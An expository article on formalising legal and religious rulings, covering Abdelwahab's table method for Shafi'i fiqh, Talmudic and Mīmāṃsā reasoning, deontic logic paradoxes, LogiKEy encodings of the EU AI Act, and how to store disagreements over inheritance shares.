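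Requiring a complete table also removes the main reason to look for causes. A jurist who knows that wine is forbidden looks for the cause to decide whether beer is forbidden too, but the table must already contain the ruling on beer. The algorithm could still help summarise the law of a school or find the rows on which two schools differ, which Abdelwahab suggests as an application.

Some of the extracted causes may also be superfluous. Abdelwahab proves that no minimal rule contains an unnecessary condition, but a whole rule can still be unnecessary. If an office let staff leave early on Fridays when their work is finished, and on other days when they are ill, the algorithm would list both rules as causes, along with a third, "finished and ill", which is valid on any day. The third rule is unnecessary because everyone it covers is already covered by one of the first two.

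Large tables are impractical to fill in. A table for ten questions has 1,024 rows, and one for thirty has about a billion. Abdelwahab expects a chapter to need ten questions at most, and proposes passing the result of one small table to the next. In his example, the tables for purification, prayer and pilgrimage have 32, 16 and 8 rows, for a total of 56 instead of the 1,024 in a single table.

However, the example passes the wrong result to the prayer table. The table should take as input whether the worshipper is pure, but it receives whether tayammum is permitted. Tayammum is not permitted for someone who is already pure, because there is no impurity to remove. Followed literally, the combined tables would therefore forbid prayer to anyone who had just washed. Checking directly whether the worshipper is pure would easily fix this, but the theorems about the algorithm would also hold for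 the faulty version.

The program also cannot detect when a chapter is not really closed. Abdelwahab says that jurists must reopen a chapter if a new case needs a concept outside the list. Suppose a healthy traveller finds water on sale at ten times the usual price. The user can truthfully enter "water available", and the four-question table then forbids tayammum. Shafi'i law does not oblige the traveller to pay more than the normal price, but the table has no column for price. Abdelwahab's broader column would let the user enter the high price as a valid excuse. Such broad concepts help explain how 15 billion questions could shrink to 32 rows, but a person must still decide what counts as an excuse.

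Abdelwahab says the framework's results depend on the chapter being closed, and he does not claim that every chapter is. In *Theoretical Foundations*, he claims completeness only relative to the chosen concepts, questions and rules. He treats turning a tradition's rulings into formal rules as a separate research task. The first test of the whole process, on one small chapter such as tayammum, is future work.

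### Repairing the sample rule

*Theoretical Foundations* does follow one question through the proposed system on paper. A user writes, in fully vowelled Arabic, that he is ill and ritually impure, that the time for the afternoon prayer has begun, and that he has clean earth but no water. He asks whether tayammum is permissible. In the notation of the earlier examples, Abdelwahab's rule is:

```
permissible(tayammum) if health_state(P, sick)
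    and purification_state(P, minor_impurity)
    and current_time(asr)
    and unavailable(water) and available(clean_earth)
```

P is a person, and asr is the afternoon prayer. The rule gives the right answer for this user but the wrong one for many others. *Reliance of the Traveller*, a standard Shafi'i manual by the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Naqib, treats lack of water and illness as separate reasons for tayammum. The table compares the rule with the manual for people who are impure and have clean earth.

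| Case | Sample rule | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy traveller without water, afternoon prayer | No permission | Permitted |
| Ill person with water that would harm them, afternoon prayer | No permission | Permitted |
| Ill person without water, dawn prayer | No permission | Permitted |
| Healthy person with water, when the database also describes an ill person without it, afternoon prayer | Permission | Not permitted |

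The first two errors occur because the rule requires both illness and lack of water. Abdelwahab presents the rule as an example of what the table method produces, but his table for tayammum gives two separate rules. The third error occurs because the rule mentions only the afternoon prayer.

The fourth could be the most dangerous in a shared database. Suppose Amina is ill and impure and has earth but no water, while Bilal is healthy and lives beside a well. Once someone enters Amina's facts, the program derives permissible(tayammum). This conclusion is not tied to a person, so Bilal gets the same answer if he asks the same question. The facts about water and earth are not tied to a person either, so the database cannot record that Bilal has water and Amina does not.

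The repair needs two rules, and each of them has to name the person throughout:

```
may_do_tayammum(P, R) if impure(P) and time_has_begun(R)
    and has_clean_earth(P) and lacks_water(P)

may_do_tayammum(P, R) if impure(P) and time_has_begun(R)
    and has_clean_earth(P) and water_would_harm(P)
```

R is the prayer the person wants to purify for. The second rule uses "water would harm" instead of "ill" because the manual does not excuse somebody with a mild illness that water would not make worse. "Impure" replaces "minor impurity" because tayammum can also substitute for the full bath that Muslims need after sex.

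These rules match the manual better, but the entry still doesn't derive them from Qur'an 5:6. That would require at least two interpretive premises. One is the majority reading, on which the condition "find no water" does not apply to the ill. The other concerns the time of prayer. The verse begins by addressing believers when they rise to pray, and Ibn Rushd reports that the Shafi'i and Maliki schools allow tayammum only after the time for the prayer has begun. Abu Hanifa did not require this, so a Hanafi encoder would leave out `time_has_begun(R)`.

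Abdelwahab treats a ruling's derivation from a rule in the system as the reason for the ruling, so even a ruling derived from the faulty sample rule has a reason. A believer who asks why a ruling holds will probably want to see the steps that connect it to the verse.

### The Talmudic argument from lighter to weightier

In Jewish law, one principle for extending scripture is the *kal va-homer*, an argument from a lighter case to a weightier one. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic discussion, uses it in the tractate Bava Metzia to decide whether someone who borrows an animal must pay if it is stolen. As the rabbis read Exodus 22, a person paid to look after an animal must compensate the owner if it is stolen, but not if it dies or is injured by accident. A borrower must pay if the animal dies or is injured, but the text has no explicit rule for theft from a borrower.

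With 1 for "must pay" and 0 for "need not pay", the rulings form a small matrix:

| | Death or injury | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Paid keeper | 0 | 1 |
| Borrower | 1 | ? |

The rabbis argue that if even the paid keeper, who has the lighter liability, must pay for theft, the borrower certainly must.

Michael Abraham, Dov Gabbay and Uri Schild model this kind of reasoning in *Analysis of the Talmudic Argumentum a Fortiori Inference Rule* (2009). Their method fills the blank with 0 and then with 1, and keeps the value that gives the matrix a simpler explanation. In this case that value is 1, because the borrower is then at least as liable as the keeper in both columns and a single scale of responsibility explains all four entries. If the blank were 0, each would be more liable than the other in one column, and the explanation would need two independent factors.

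This method starts from an incomplete table, which Abdelwahab's algorithm cannot do. But its answer does not follow by deduction, since a legislature could reasonably make borrowers pay for accidents but not for theft. A checker could confirm that a program had compared the two matrices correctly, but the preference for simpler explanations is itself an interpretive premise.

The rabbis can refute such an argument by finding another respect in which the supposedly lighter case is stricter. If the paid keeper had some duty that the borrower lacked, neither value for the blank would let the two be ranked on a single scale. The method of Abraham, Gabbay and Schild allows for this because it can leave a blank undecided.

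Encoding a famous dispute in the Mishnah, the rabbinic law code on which the Talmud comments, requires one more premise. If an ox eats or tramples someone's property in a public place, its owner pays nothing, but on the victim's land the owner pays in full. If an ox with no history of goring gores another animal in a public place, its owner pays half the damage. The dispute is over what the owner pays if the ox gores an animal on the victim's land. Rabbi Tarfon argued that the owner must pay in full because goring is the more serious case. The other sages required only half, answering that a conclusion may not go beyond the case from which it starts. An encoding would need a value for half payment and a premise specifying whether the sages' limit applies.

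### Digitized texts and rulings

Searchable online archives contain much of the source material for such derivations, but not the derivations themselves. Sefaria, a free library of Jewish texts, links passages to related verses and commentaries. Bar-Ilan University's Responsa Project, which dates from the 1960s, lets users search a large collection of rabbinic answers, and the Shamela library offers thousands of Arabic books.

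Mabrouk's *A Model-based Semantic Network for Smart Representation* proposes a more structured database of Shafi'i rulings. Each ruling would have separate fields for elements such as its conditions, and would be linked to other rulings that share an element. A user could, for example, ask whether every act of worship requires an intention, or compare the required parts of wudu with those of the full bath. If no stored ruling matched a question, the program would fall back on general maxims.

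Mabrouk treats deriving rulings from the sources as out of scope and would rely on jurists to supply and confirm them. The database could record that a Shafi'i husband must free a believing slave after zihar, and a Hanafi version could record that freeing any slave is enough, but neither would contain the interpretive premise that explains the difference.

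## A formal logic of duties and permissions

Ben might keep Anna's bicycle even though he has a duty to return it. The rule "if the lender asks, the borrower returns the thing" would then be false, so the sample entry used `must_return`. But the program treats `must_return` only as a label. If another rule produced `must_not_return(ben, bicycle, anna)`, the program would store both facts without detecting the conflict.

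An encoder could add a rule for each connection of this kind, but a large database would need a great many rules. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, is an attempt to state the connections once, in a form that applies to all duties. It also has to allow for broken duties, because many rulings set out what to do after a breach, such as pay compensation or free a slave.

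### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched the modern subject in 1951 by comparing "obligatory" with "necessary". According to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), later work turned his idea into standard deontic logic, which takes obligation as basic. Op means that p ought to be the case. The prohibition of p is O¬p, an obligation that p not be the case, and the permission of p is ¬O¬p, the absence of a prohibition. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, give its two axioms:

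```
K:  O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
D:  ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)
```

Under K, if p is obligatory and "if p then q" is obligatory, then q is obligatory. D rules out conflicting obligations. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Together with K, this rule implies that if p is obligatory and logically implies q, then q is obligatory too.

Logicians usually picture a set of ideal worlds in which everyone does everything they ought to, and Op is true if p holds in all of them. This picture explains the axioms but also shows a weakness, since no ideal world contains a broken duty.

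Under closure, a duty to post a letter produces a duty to post it or burn it, because posting the letter logically implies posting it or burning it. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out this odd result in the 1940s. It is not a contradiction, but a machine must not treat burning the letter as a way of doing its duty.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a more serious problem. His example, slightly reworded, is:

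1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four could easily be true. Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells his neighbours he is coming. The contradiction then takes four steps:

```
1.  Og
2.  O(g → t)
3.  ¬g → O¬t
4.  ¬g
5.  Og → Ot       from 2 by K
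6.  Ot            from 1 and 5
7.  O¬t           from 3 and 4
8.  Ot ∧ O¬t      from 6 and 7, contradicting D
```

Changing the translation doesn't help much, because it makes one of the sentences redundant, while in English each clearly adds something to the others. If the encoder writes sentence 2 as g → Ot, the contradiction disappears, but the new formula already follows from sentence 4, because an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true. If the encoder writes sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1 by closure.

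Benzmüller and colleagues describe the same pattern in data protection. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase the data. An agreement with the customer requires it to keep data that it processes lawfully. The company has processed some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic these statements are inconsistent, and since anything follows from a contradiction, they imply an obligation to "kill the boss".

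### Conditional obligation

The usual remedy is a two-place operator, O(A/B), which means that A is obligatory given B. Chisholm's duties become O(g/⊤), O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. One way to interpret the operator is to rank possible situations and count O(A/B) as true if A holds in the best situations where B holds.

| Rank | Jones goes | Jones says he is coming |
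|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes |

In the best situation overall, Jones goes. In the best situation where he goes, he tells his neighbours, and in the best situation where he stays at home, he says nothing. All three duties therefore hold, and they remain consistent when he stays at home.

A machine advising Jones still has to work out what he should do now. In the best situation he tells his neighbours, so the ranking also makes O(t/⊤) true. If the machine dropped the conditions from both O(t/⊤) and O(¬t/¬g) whenever they held, the contradiction would return. To avoid this, it needs to track which facts are settled. While Jones can still catch the bus, he should go and say so, but once the last bus has left he should say nothing. The philosophers José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a conditional logic for such cases, which separates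 ideal from actual obligations.

A condition can also mark an exception to a duty instead of a breach. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule against garden fences. Dog owners must have a fence, and anyone who breaks the rule must make their fence white. O(fence/dog) and O(white/fence) have the same form, but a dog owner with a fence has done nothing wrong, while a neighbour without a dog breaks the rule even if their fence is white. A database should therefore record whether a condition is an exception to a duty or a breach of it.

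### Three statuses or five

Standard deontic logic sorts acts into obligatory, forbidden and optional, where an optional act is one that people may either do or omit. Fiqh has five statuses, which jurists commonly explain by reward and punishment from God:

| Status in fiqh | Doing the act | Omitting the act | Standard deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Reward | Punishment | Obligatory |
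| Recommended | Reward | No punishment | Optional |
| Neutral | Neither | Neither | Optional |
| Disapproved | No punishment | Reward | Optional |
| Forbidden | Punishment | Reward | Forbidden |

Shafi'i jurists, for example, recommend cleaning the teeth before wudu and disapprove of wasting water during it. A program with three statuses could correctly label both as optional, but it could not show that the first is recommended and the second discouraged. If the encoder instead recorded "recommended" acts as "obligatory", the program would classify not cleaning the teeth as a sin.

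Adding an operator for "recommended" doesn't solve the problem if the encoder gives it the same rules as O. Shafi'i jurists generally recommend praying the dawn prayer early in its time. Praying it early implies praying it, so closure would make the prayer itself merely recommended, and the program would treat it as something people may skip without punishment.

### Taking axioms from Sanskrit commentaries

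From the last centuries BCE to the twentieth century, the Mīmāṃsā school interpreted the commands of the Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism. Its scholars assumed that the Vedas never contradict themselves, and used general principles called *nyāyas* to explain apparent conflicts. In *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (2015), Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues built a logic from these principles instead of starting with an existing deontic logic.

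The commentaries mostly apply the principles to particular rituals without listing them. Elisa Freschi, a Sanskritist, and three logicians therefore had to find relevant passages, translate them, state each principle in general terms and turn it into a formula. They considered about 200 principles, of which about 50 concerned duties. Three became axioms:

| Name used here | Principle | Source | Axiom |
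|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | If doing A presupposes doing B, a duty to do A is also a duty to do B | Rāmānujācārya's *Tantrarahasya* | (□(A → B) ∧ O(A/C)) → O(B/C) |
| Half-hen | Nobody can have a duty to use the same thing for two incompatible purposes at once | Kumārila's *Tantravārttika*, among others | □(A → ¬B) → ¬(O(A/C) ∧ O(B/C)) |
| Equivalence | If two conditions always coincide, a duty under one is a duty under the other | Śabara's commentary, on who may sacrifice | (□(B ↔ C) ∧ O(A/B)) → O(A/C) |

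The box □ means "necessarily" and keeps the axioms from relying on coincidences. Mīmāṃsā authors had no separate concept of necessity, so the rules for □ don't come from the commentaries. The team chose a standard system, S4, for simplicity. Their use of classical logic does have textual support, since the philosopher Jayanta accepts that denying one of two contradictory statements establishes the other.

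The closure axiom is broader than its source. Baking bread presupposes making dough, so a duty to bake bread includes a duty to make dough. But the axiom also makes every necessary consequence of a duty a duty, including Ross's "post the letter or burn it", which is not a presupposition of posting the letter.

### The Śyena sacrifice

The Śyena is a one-day ritual that is supposed to kill the sacrificer's enemy. The Vedas prescribe it for people who desire to harm an enemy, but they also command people not to harm any living being. Ciabattoni and colleagues write this as:

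```
O(¬harm/⊤)
O(śyena/desire)
śyena → harm_enemy
harm_enemy → harm
```

In standard deontic logic, anyone who desires to harm an enemy has a duty to perform the Śyena sacrifice. Because performing it implies causing harm, and duties are closed under implication, that person also has a duty to harm, which contradicts the duty not to harm.

The Mīmāṃsā logic also yields a duty to harm, but only given a desire to harm an enemy, written O(harm/desire). The half-hen axiom forbids conflicting duties only when they have the same condition. The equivalence axiom can't bring the two duties under one condition, because people don't always have that desire. The team proved by an exhaustive search that no contradiction follows, and confirmed this with a model of eight situations. The table condenses them to six by merging the two kinds of harm without the ritual.

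| What the person does | Without the desire | With the desire |
|---|---|---|
| Harms nobody | Breaks no rule | Breaks the Śyena rule |
| Harms somebody without the ritual | Breaks the harm rule | Breaks both rules |
| Performs the Śyena | Breaks the harm rule | Breaks the harm rule |

A person can obey every command by neither desiring nor doing harm. This agrees with the seventh-century Mīmāṃsā philosopher Prabhākara, who held that the Vedas make the sacrifice obligatory without impelling anyone to perform it.

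The commands are therefore consistent, but the logic gives poor guidance to someone who already has the desire and will break a rule whatever they do. If a machine queried only the obligations that hold given the desire, it would get "perform the Śyena" and, by closure, "do harm". It would not get "do no harm", because no axiom extends a duty from ⊤ to a narrower condition. For the same reason, the logic cannot derive a duty not to harm anyone on Tuesdays from the general duty not to harm. A machine would have to check each possible act against every command whose condition holds.

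### Later versions of the logic

The 2015 logic can express "do not harm" only as a duty to refrain from harm, which Mīmāṃsā authors distinguish from a prohibition. If refraining from lies is obligatory, truthful people earn a reward, but if lying is forbidden, they only avoid a sanction. Van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore give prohibition its own operator in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy*. They also replace S4 with S5, a stronger logic of necessity.

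Their paper formalises three explanations of why nobody should perform the Śyena. Prabhākara considered the ritual a real duty for those who desire to kill. He treated that desire as an irreversible decision, so the duty applies only after a person has gone wrong, like Jones's duty to say nothing when he stays at home. Kumārila, also from the seventh century, considered the ritual an elective method for getting a result, which people do no wrong by leaving unused. Maṇḍana, in the eighth century, reduced all commands to statements about the results of actions. The Śyena brings about an enemy's death but also bad karma, and no rational person would accept that exchange.

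If someone wants to kill an enemy but does nothing, they have broken a duty on Prabhākara's account but not on Kumārila's. The choice of logic is therefore also an interpretive premise, and a database entry should name the logic it uses.

The team proved that Prabhākara's position is consistent, and van Berkel and colleagues later found consistent formal versions of Kumārila's and Maṇḍana's positions as well. *Indian sacred texts and the logic of computer ethics* (2018), a press release from the Vienna University of Technology, overstates the team's result by claiming that they had proved Prabhākara right and settled the dispute.

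In *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions*, Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) add a permission operator. Everything obligatory is also permitted in standard deontic logic, but a permission in Mīmāṃsā is always an exception to a prohibition or to a duty to refrain, and refraining remains better. For example, people may eat at the house of a sacrificer who has just bought soma, a plant used in the ritual, but they earn merit by declining. Such an act resembles a "disapproved" act in fiqh, except that a disapproved act need not be an exception to anything. Acts that no command mentions fall outside the system, much like neutral acts.

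The team also adopted the principle that commands concern only acts that a person can both perform and omit. This contradicted the original closure axiom, under which a duty extends to everything it implies. Every act implies every logical truth, so any duty would have produced a duty to make a logical truth true, which nobody can fail to do. The team therefore restricted closure to consequences that are not already necessary. A duty to post a letter still implies a duty to post it or burn it.

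### LogiKEy

Researchers disagree about which deontic logic is right, so Benzmüller and colleagues proposed a common platform for comparing several. This approach developed into LogiKEy, which represents other logics inside higher-order logic. In higher-order logic, one can make general statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks proofs in higher-order logic and has tools that search for them.

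In this approach, a sentence such as "Jones goes" becomes a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. Obligation then has an ordinary definition:

```
(O p)(w) = for every v, if R(w, v) then p(v)
```

R(w, v) means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w. To get a different logic, the user changes the definition and keeps the same tools. These include Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples.

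LogiKEy has three layers: logics, the laws or moral theories written in them, and individual cases. Benzmüller and colleagues tested the data-protection example in Carmo and Jones's logic, which avoids the contradiction and still requires the company to erase the data. They also tried input/output logic, which works directly with "if … then" norms. The tools proved the duty to erase within milliseconds and found counterexamples to two conclusions that should not follow.

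### Encoding parts of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, lists what a logic would need to represent the Act: duties, prohibitions and permissions, duties that arise from a breach, duties of particular agents, beliefs, time, exceptions and vague terms. The reported experiments cover duties, prohibitions, permissions, breaches and agents.

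Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them comply with the Act. Article 20 tells providers what to do if a system does not comply. In simplified notation, the encoding in Carmo and Jones's logic is:

```
high_risk(x) → O comply(x)
high_risk(x) ∧ ¬comply(x) → O inform(x)
O(comply(x) → ¬inform(x))
high_risk(s) ∧ ¬comply(s)
```

Here "inform" means telling the authorities, and s is an invented system. Isabelle proved that the provider ought to inform them, and Nitpick found a counterexample to the absurd claim that there is a duty to "kill everyone". *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (Lawniczak, 2025) shows that the same articles lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

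That contradiction depends on the third formula, which the Act does not state. Lawniczak added it to complete Chisholm's pattern, and acknowledges in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". Without the formula, standard deontic logic would still imply, oddly, that the provider ought to comply and also to report that it hasn't complied.

The encoding also departs from the text of Article 20, which applies to providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not comply. The formula applies only if the system actually does not comply, so a provider with a reasonable but mistaken suspicion has a duty under the Act but not under the formula.

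Lawniczak reports that the logic adequately represented the first three prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and that the tools reasoned about them correctly. But the formula for social scoring covers only systems used by or for public authorities, a limit that appeared in the Commission's 2021 draft but not in the enacted text. The encoded ban would therefore not cover a private company's scoring system, and every proof about the ban would still pass the checker.

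Agents were harder to represent. In one logic of agents' choices, Nitpick could not find a model to confirm that the axioms were consistent, probably because all the models are infinite. Lawniczak extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. A version with fixed types of agent handled breaches, but Nitpick found no models with more than two possible worlds. A more flexible version handled breaches poorly, and Nitpick found only models with a single world. Encoding the Act often requires a logic that handles both agents and breaches, for example when a body that certifies AI systems breaks its duties and its supervising authority has to act.

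### Expressive power and guaranteed answers

Higher-order logic can express all these systems, but it is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every formula whether it is provable. Abdelwahab's Horn rules are much more limited, but programs written in them always stop because they can produce only a finite number of facts. With 100 names, for example, a three-place label such as `must_return` can appear in at most 100³, or one million, facts.

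The guarantee depends on leaving out functions, which can create new names without end. From "Adam is a person" and "the firstborn of every person is a person", a program would derive that Adam's firstborn is a person, then the firstborn of that firstborn, and so on forever.

The 2015 Mīmāṃsā logic lies in between. A search for a proof uses only parts of the original formula, so it always finishes, although the time may grow exponentially with the formula's length. The logic can express duties, but not general statements about "every borrower". Ciabattoni and colleagues note that the principle tying each duty to the person a command identifies seems to need such statements.

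Lawniczak points out that a decidable problem can remain decidable after translation into higher-order logic, because the translated problem falls within a decidable part of that logic. Undecidability also affects only the search for a derivation, so a computer can still check one that has been found. Scholars could therefore use higher-order logic to test a body of rulings for contradictions over days or weeks, and give a machine simpler rules for immediate use. Those rules would need to be checked separately against the original.

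A machine that searched for proofs in higher-order logic while operating would need a time limit. In one of Lawniczak's tests of the flexible agent logic, Nitpick ran out of time on the duties in Article 16. A search for a prohibition that runs out of time does not show that the act is permitted.

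## Exceptions, conflicts and rival authorities

Suppose scholars pool the rulings of several schools and a search turns up a contradiction. In classical logic they cannot simply leave it there, because a contradiction proves every statement, as it did in the data-protection example. Take the husband who frees a Christian slave after an oath of zihar. Let a mean that he has atoned, and let q be any statement at all:

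```
1.  a          Hanafi ruling
2.  ¬a         Shafi'i ruling
3.  a ∨ q      from 1
4.  q          from 2 and 3
```

If a is true, then "a or q" is true. Line 2 rules out a, so q must be true. The two rulings together therefore prove both that Ben may keep Anna's bicycle and that he may not.

A program that runs only Horn rules cannot take steps 3 and 4, but it still gives the husband two answers, and what a machine does may depend on which answer it happens to look up.

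### Rules that give way to other rules

Lawyers avoid most contradictions by treating rules as defeasible, meaning that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule supports the opposite. Catala's exceptions work this way when the exceptions are explicit in the text. Where they aren't, lawyers fall back on general priorities, preferring a specific rule to a general one, a higher authority to a lower one, and a later rule to an earlier one.

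A program can apply these priorities by collecting every rule whose conditions hold and accepting a conclusion only if some rule for it beats every applicable rule against it. Two sayings of the Prophet about the tax on crops illustrate this. One sets the tax at a tenth, or a twentieth if the farmer has to irrigate the crops. The other exempts amounts below five *wasqs*, or camel-loads.

```
r1:  owes_tax(F)      if harvest(F, Q)
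r2:  not owes_tax(F)  if harvest(F, Q) and Q < 5
```

F is the farmer and Q the number of loads. If a farmer harvests four loads, both rules apply. r2 is more specific, so he pays nothing under the preference for specific rules. But if the saying behind r1 came later, he pays under the preference for later rules. Most jurists exempt him, while Abu Hanifa taxed even small harvests. Ibn Rushd traces the disagreement to how a general text relates to a specific one when nobody knows which came later.

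If the encoder gives the program both priorities without ranking them, r1 beats r2 and r2 beats r1, so the program accepts both conclusions and the contradiction returns. European lawyers have a maxim that a later general law does not displace an earlier specific one, while Hanafi jurists generally hold that it does. Whichever ranking the encoder chooses adds another interpretive premise.

In fiqh, a later text can abrogate, or cancel, the ruling of an earlier one. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *INHERITANCE ii. ISLAMIC PERIOD*, Qur'an 8:72–75 let the Muslims who had emigrated from Mecca and their helpers in Medina inherit from each other, to the exclusion of their relatives. Some scholars hold that 4:33 abrogated this arrangement, and others that 33:6 did. Jurists of the Imami or Ja'fari school, the main school of Shi'ite law, regard 8:75 as still in force. Because the verse gives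 preference to blood relatives, they use it to support treating relatives through women and relatives through men as equals. An encoder who marked the whole passage as cancelled would delete a premise of Ja'fari inheritance law.

Defeasible rules also make more work for the proof checker. To confirm that the farmer owes nothing, it must check that no stronger rule applies to him, so it needs the whole database and not only the steps of the derivation.

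### An estate that is too small for its heirs

A man dies and leaves a wife, two daughters, a father and a mother. Under Qur'an 4:11–12, the wife receives an eighth, each parent a sixth, and the daughters two-thirds between them. (The verse speaks of more than two daughters, but most jurists extend it to two.) The shares come to more than the estate:

1/8 + 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 3/24 + 16/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 = 27/24

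The usual priority rules do not help, because all four shares come from two neighbouring verses of the same book and none is an exception to another. No two of the shares conflict by themselves either. If any one of the heirs had died earlier, the other shares would fit within the estate.

The four Sunni schools reduce every share in the same proportion, a method they call *'awl*. Multiplying each share by 24/27 brings the total to 1, and the wife receives 1/8 × 24/27 = 1/9. Ja'fari jurists leave the wife and parents with their full shares and give the daughters the rest, which is 24/24 − 3/24 − 4/24 − 4/24 = 13/24. For an estate of 216 gold coins, after debts and bequests, the results are:

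| Heir | Qur'anic share | Sunni division | Ja'fari division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 3/27 = 24 coins | 3/24 = 27 coins |
| Two daughters together | 2/3 | 16/27 = 128 coins | 13/24 = 117 coins |
| Father | 1/6 | 4/27 = 32 coins | 4/24 = 36 coins |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4/27 = 32 coins | 4/24 = 36 coins |
| Total | 27/24 | 216 coins | 216 coins |

Sunni tradition traces 'awl to the second caliph, Umar. A woman had died leaving a husband entitled to half her estate and two sisters entitled to two-thirds. Umar consulted the Prophet's companions and reduced both shares in proportion. Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet, objected. Ja'fari jurists side with him and argue that God, who can count the grains of sand, would not have prescribed shares that exceed the estate. They therefore reduce the shares of only some heirs. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, these are the heirs who in other cases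 take whatever is left over and so may receive more.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the verses contain neither rule. Jurists supplied the rules to resolve the conflict, and they disagree about which to use. The disagreement does not exactly follow the Sunni-Shi'ite divide, since the Zahiri school, which reads scripture very literally, also rejects 'awl.

A legislature can settle the matter for its own courts. Article 914 of Iran's Civil Code, in the English version that the UN agency WIPO publishes, assigns the shortfall to the daughters. The same translation also contains a conflict that is almost certainly due to a copying mistake. Article 903 is introduced as a list of two categories of heirs who take a third, but it lists the three categories that article 904 gives a sixth. An encoder who followed both articles would give the father two different shares, and a search for contradictions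 should catch the error.

### Three ways to store a disagreement

In the simplest design, each database follows one authority, such as the Hanafi school. Every entry must agree with that authority, and any contradiction is a mistake to correct. But schools disagree internally and change over time. Suppose a woman dies and her only heirs are her mother, who is due a sixth of the estate, and her daughter, who is due half. A third remains. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports that al-Shafi'i gave this remainder to the public treasury, while the most recent Shafi'i jurists return it to the heirs in proportion, so the mother gets a quarter of the estate and the daughter three-quarters. An entry for "the Shafi'i ruling" is therefore ambiguous unless it also has a date.

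Another design keeps all the rulings and labels each with its school:

```
share(sunni,  wife, 1/9)
share(jafari, wife, 1/8)
```

The schools cannot contradict each other as long as no rule combines conclusions with different labels. FaraidEngine's *Complete Dispute Matrix*, the documentation of a program for dividing estates, comes close to this. For each dispute, it records the opinions, who held them, which schools follow them and how they change the shares.

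The labels themselves can be contentious. FaraidEngine lists Ali, the fourth caliph and first Shi'ite imam, among the supporters of 'awl. Sunni tradition credits him with deciding this case from the pulpit, remarking that the wife's eighth had become a ninth, but Ja'fari jurists count him among the opponents. The entry for the opposing view names Ibn Abbas and the Zahiris and describes it as a minority view, but omits the Ja'fari school, whose rule is the law of Iran.

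Labels also only postpone the choice between schools. An executor can show the widow both answers but must still give her either 24 coins or 27, so somebody has to decide whether the dead man's school, the widow's or the court's governs the estate.

The remaining design merges the schools into one position. Modern legislatures have done this for inheritance. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, several codes adopt whichever school's rule is most favourable to the heirs. A team of programmers lacks a parliament's authority to do this, so it may be tempted to let the majority of jurists decide.

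### Voting on reasons and voting on results

Majority voting can produce a contradiction even if every voter is consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) retells Kornhauser and Sager's example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. All three accept that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

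| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant loses if the court votes on each issue and then applies the law, but wins if it votes on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) note that both methods give the same result in most cases, and that a court can adopt one and keep to it. But a database that stored the majority's answer to all three questions would contain a contradiction that none of the judges believes.

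Schools of law can produce the same pattern. Suppose a man performs wudu, then brushes his wife's bare hand without desire and cuts his finger so that blood flows. In broad terms, the schools differ on what breaks his state of purity:

| School | Does the touch break it? | Does the bleeding break it? | May he pray without washing again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | No | Yes | No |
| Shafi'i | Yes | No | No |
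| Maliki | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No |

A database that took the majority view on each cause would let him pray, although two of the three schools say he must wash first. Muslim jurists have long used a similar example to warn against combining the lenient rulings of different schools, because the resulting act of worship can be invalid according to every school consulted.

The same problem can arise with the estate that has too many claims. If four jurists each took the shortfall from a different heir, three of the four would support the full share for the wife, and likewise for the daughters, the father and the mother. The merged database would again award 27/24 of the estate.

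Merging by majority also discards the losing opinions, which may be needed later. Ibn Abbas lost the argument in Umar's time, and a database that kept only the winning view would have deleted the rule that Iran now applies. The Mishnah gives two reasons for recording the opinions of individuals when the law follows the majority. The first is that a later court may want to rely on them. The second, from Rabbi Judah, is that if someone cites such an opinion as a tradition, people can reply that the sages knew it and rejected it. Both reasons apply to a database, where an entry marked "rejected" lets a later authority reopen the question and shows an encoder who finds the opinion in an old book that it has already been recorded and rejected.

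### Weighing values in the wild-animal cases

Courts sometimes settle a conflict by asking which ruling better serves the values behind the law. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) encodes this kind of balancing. Bertram Lomfeld, the lawyer on the team, arranges legal values along two axes, freedom against security and utility against equality, and divides them into eight principles. On his theory, a legal rule ranks one principle above another under certain conditions. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures fail, health security outweighs freedom of movement.

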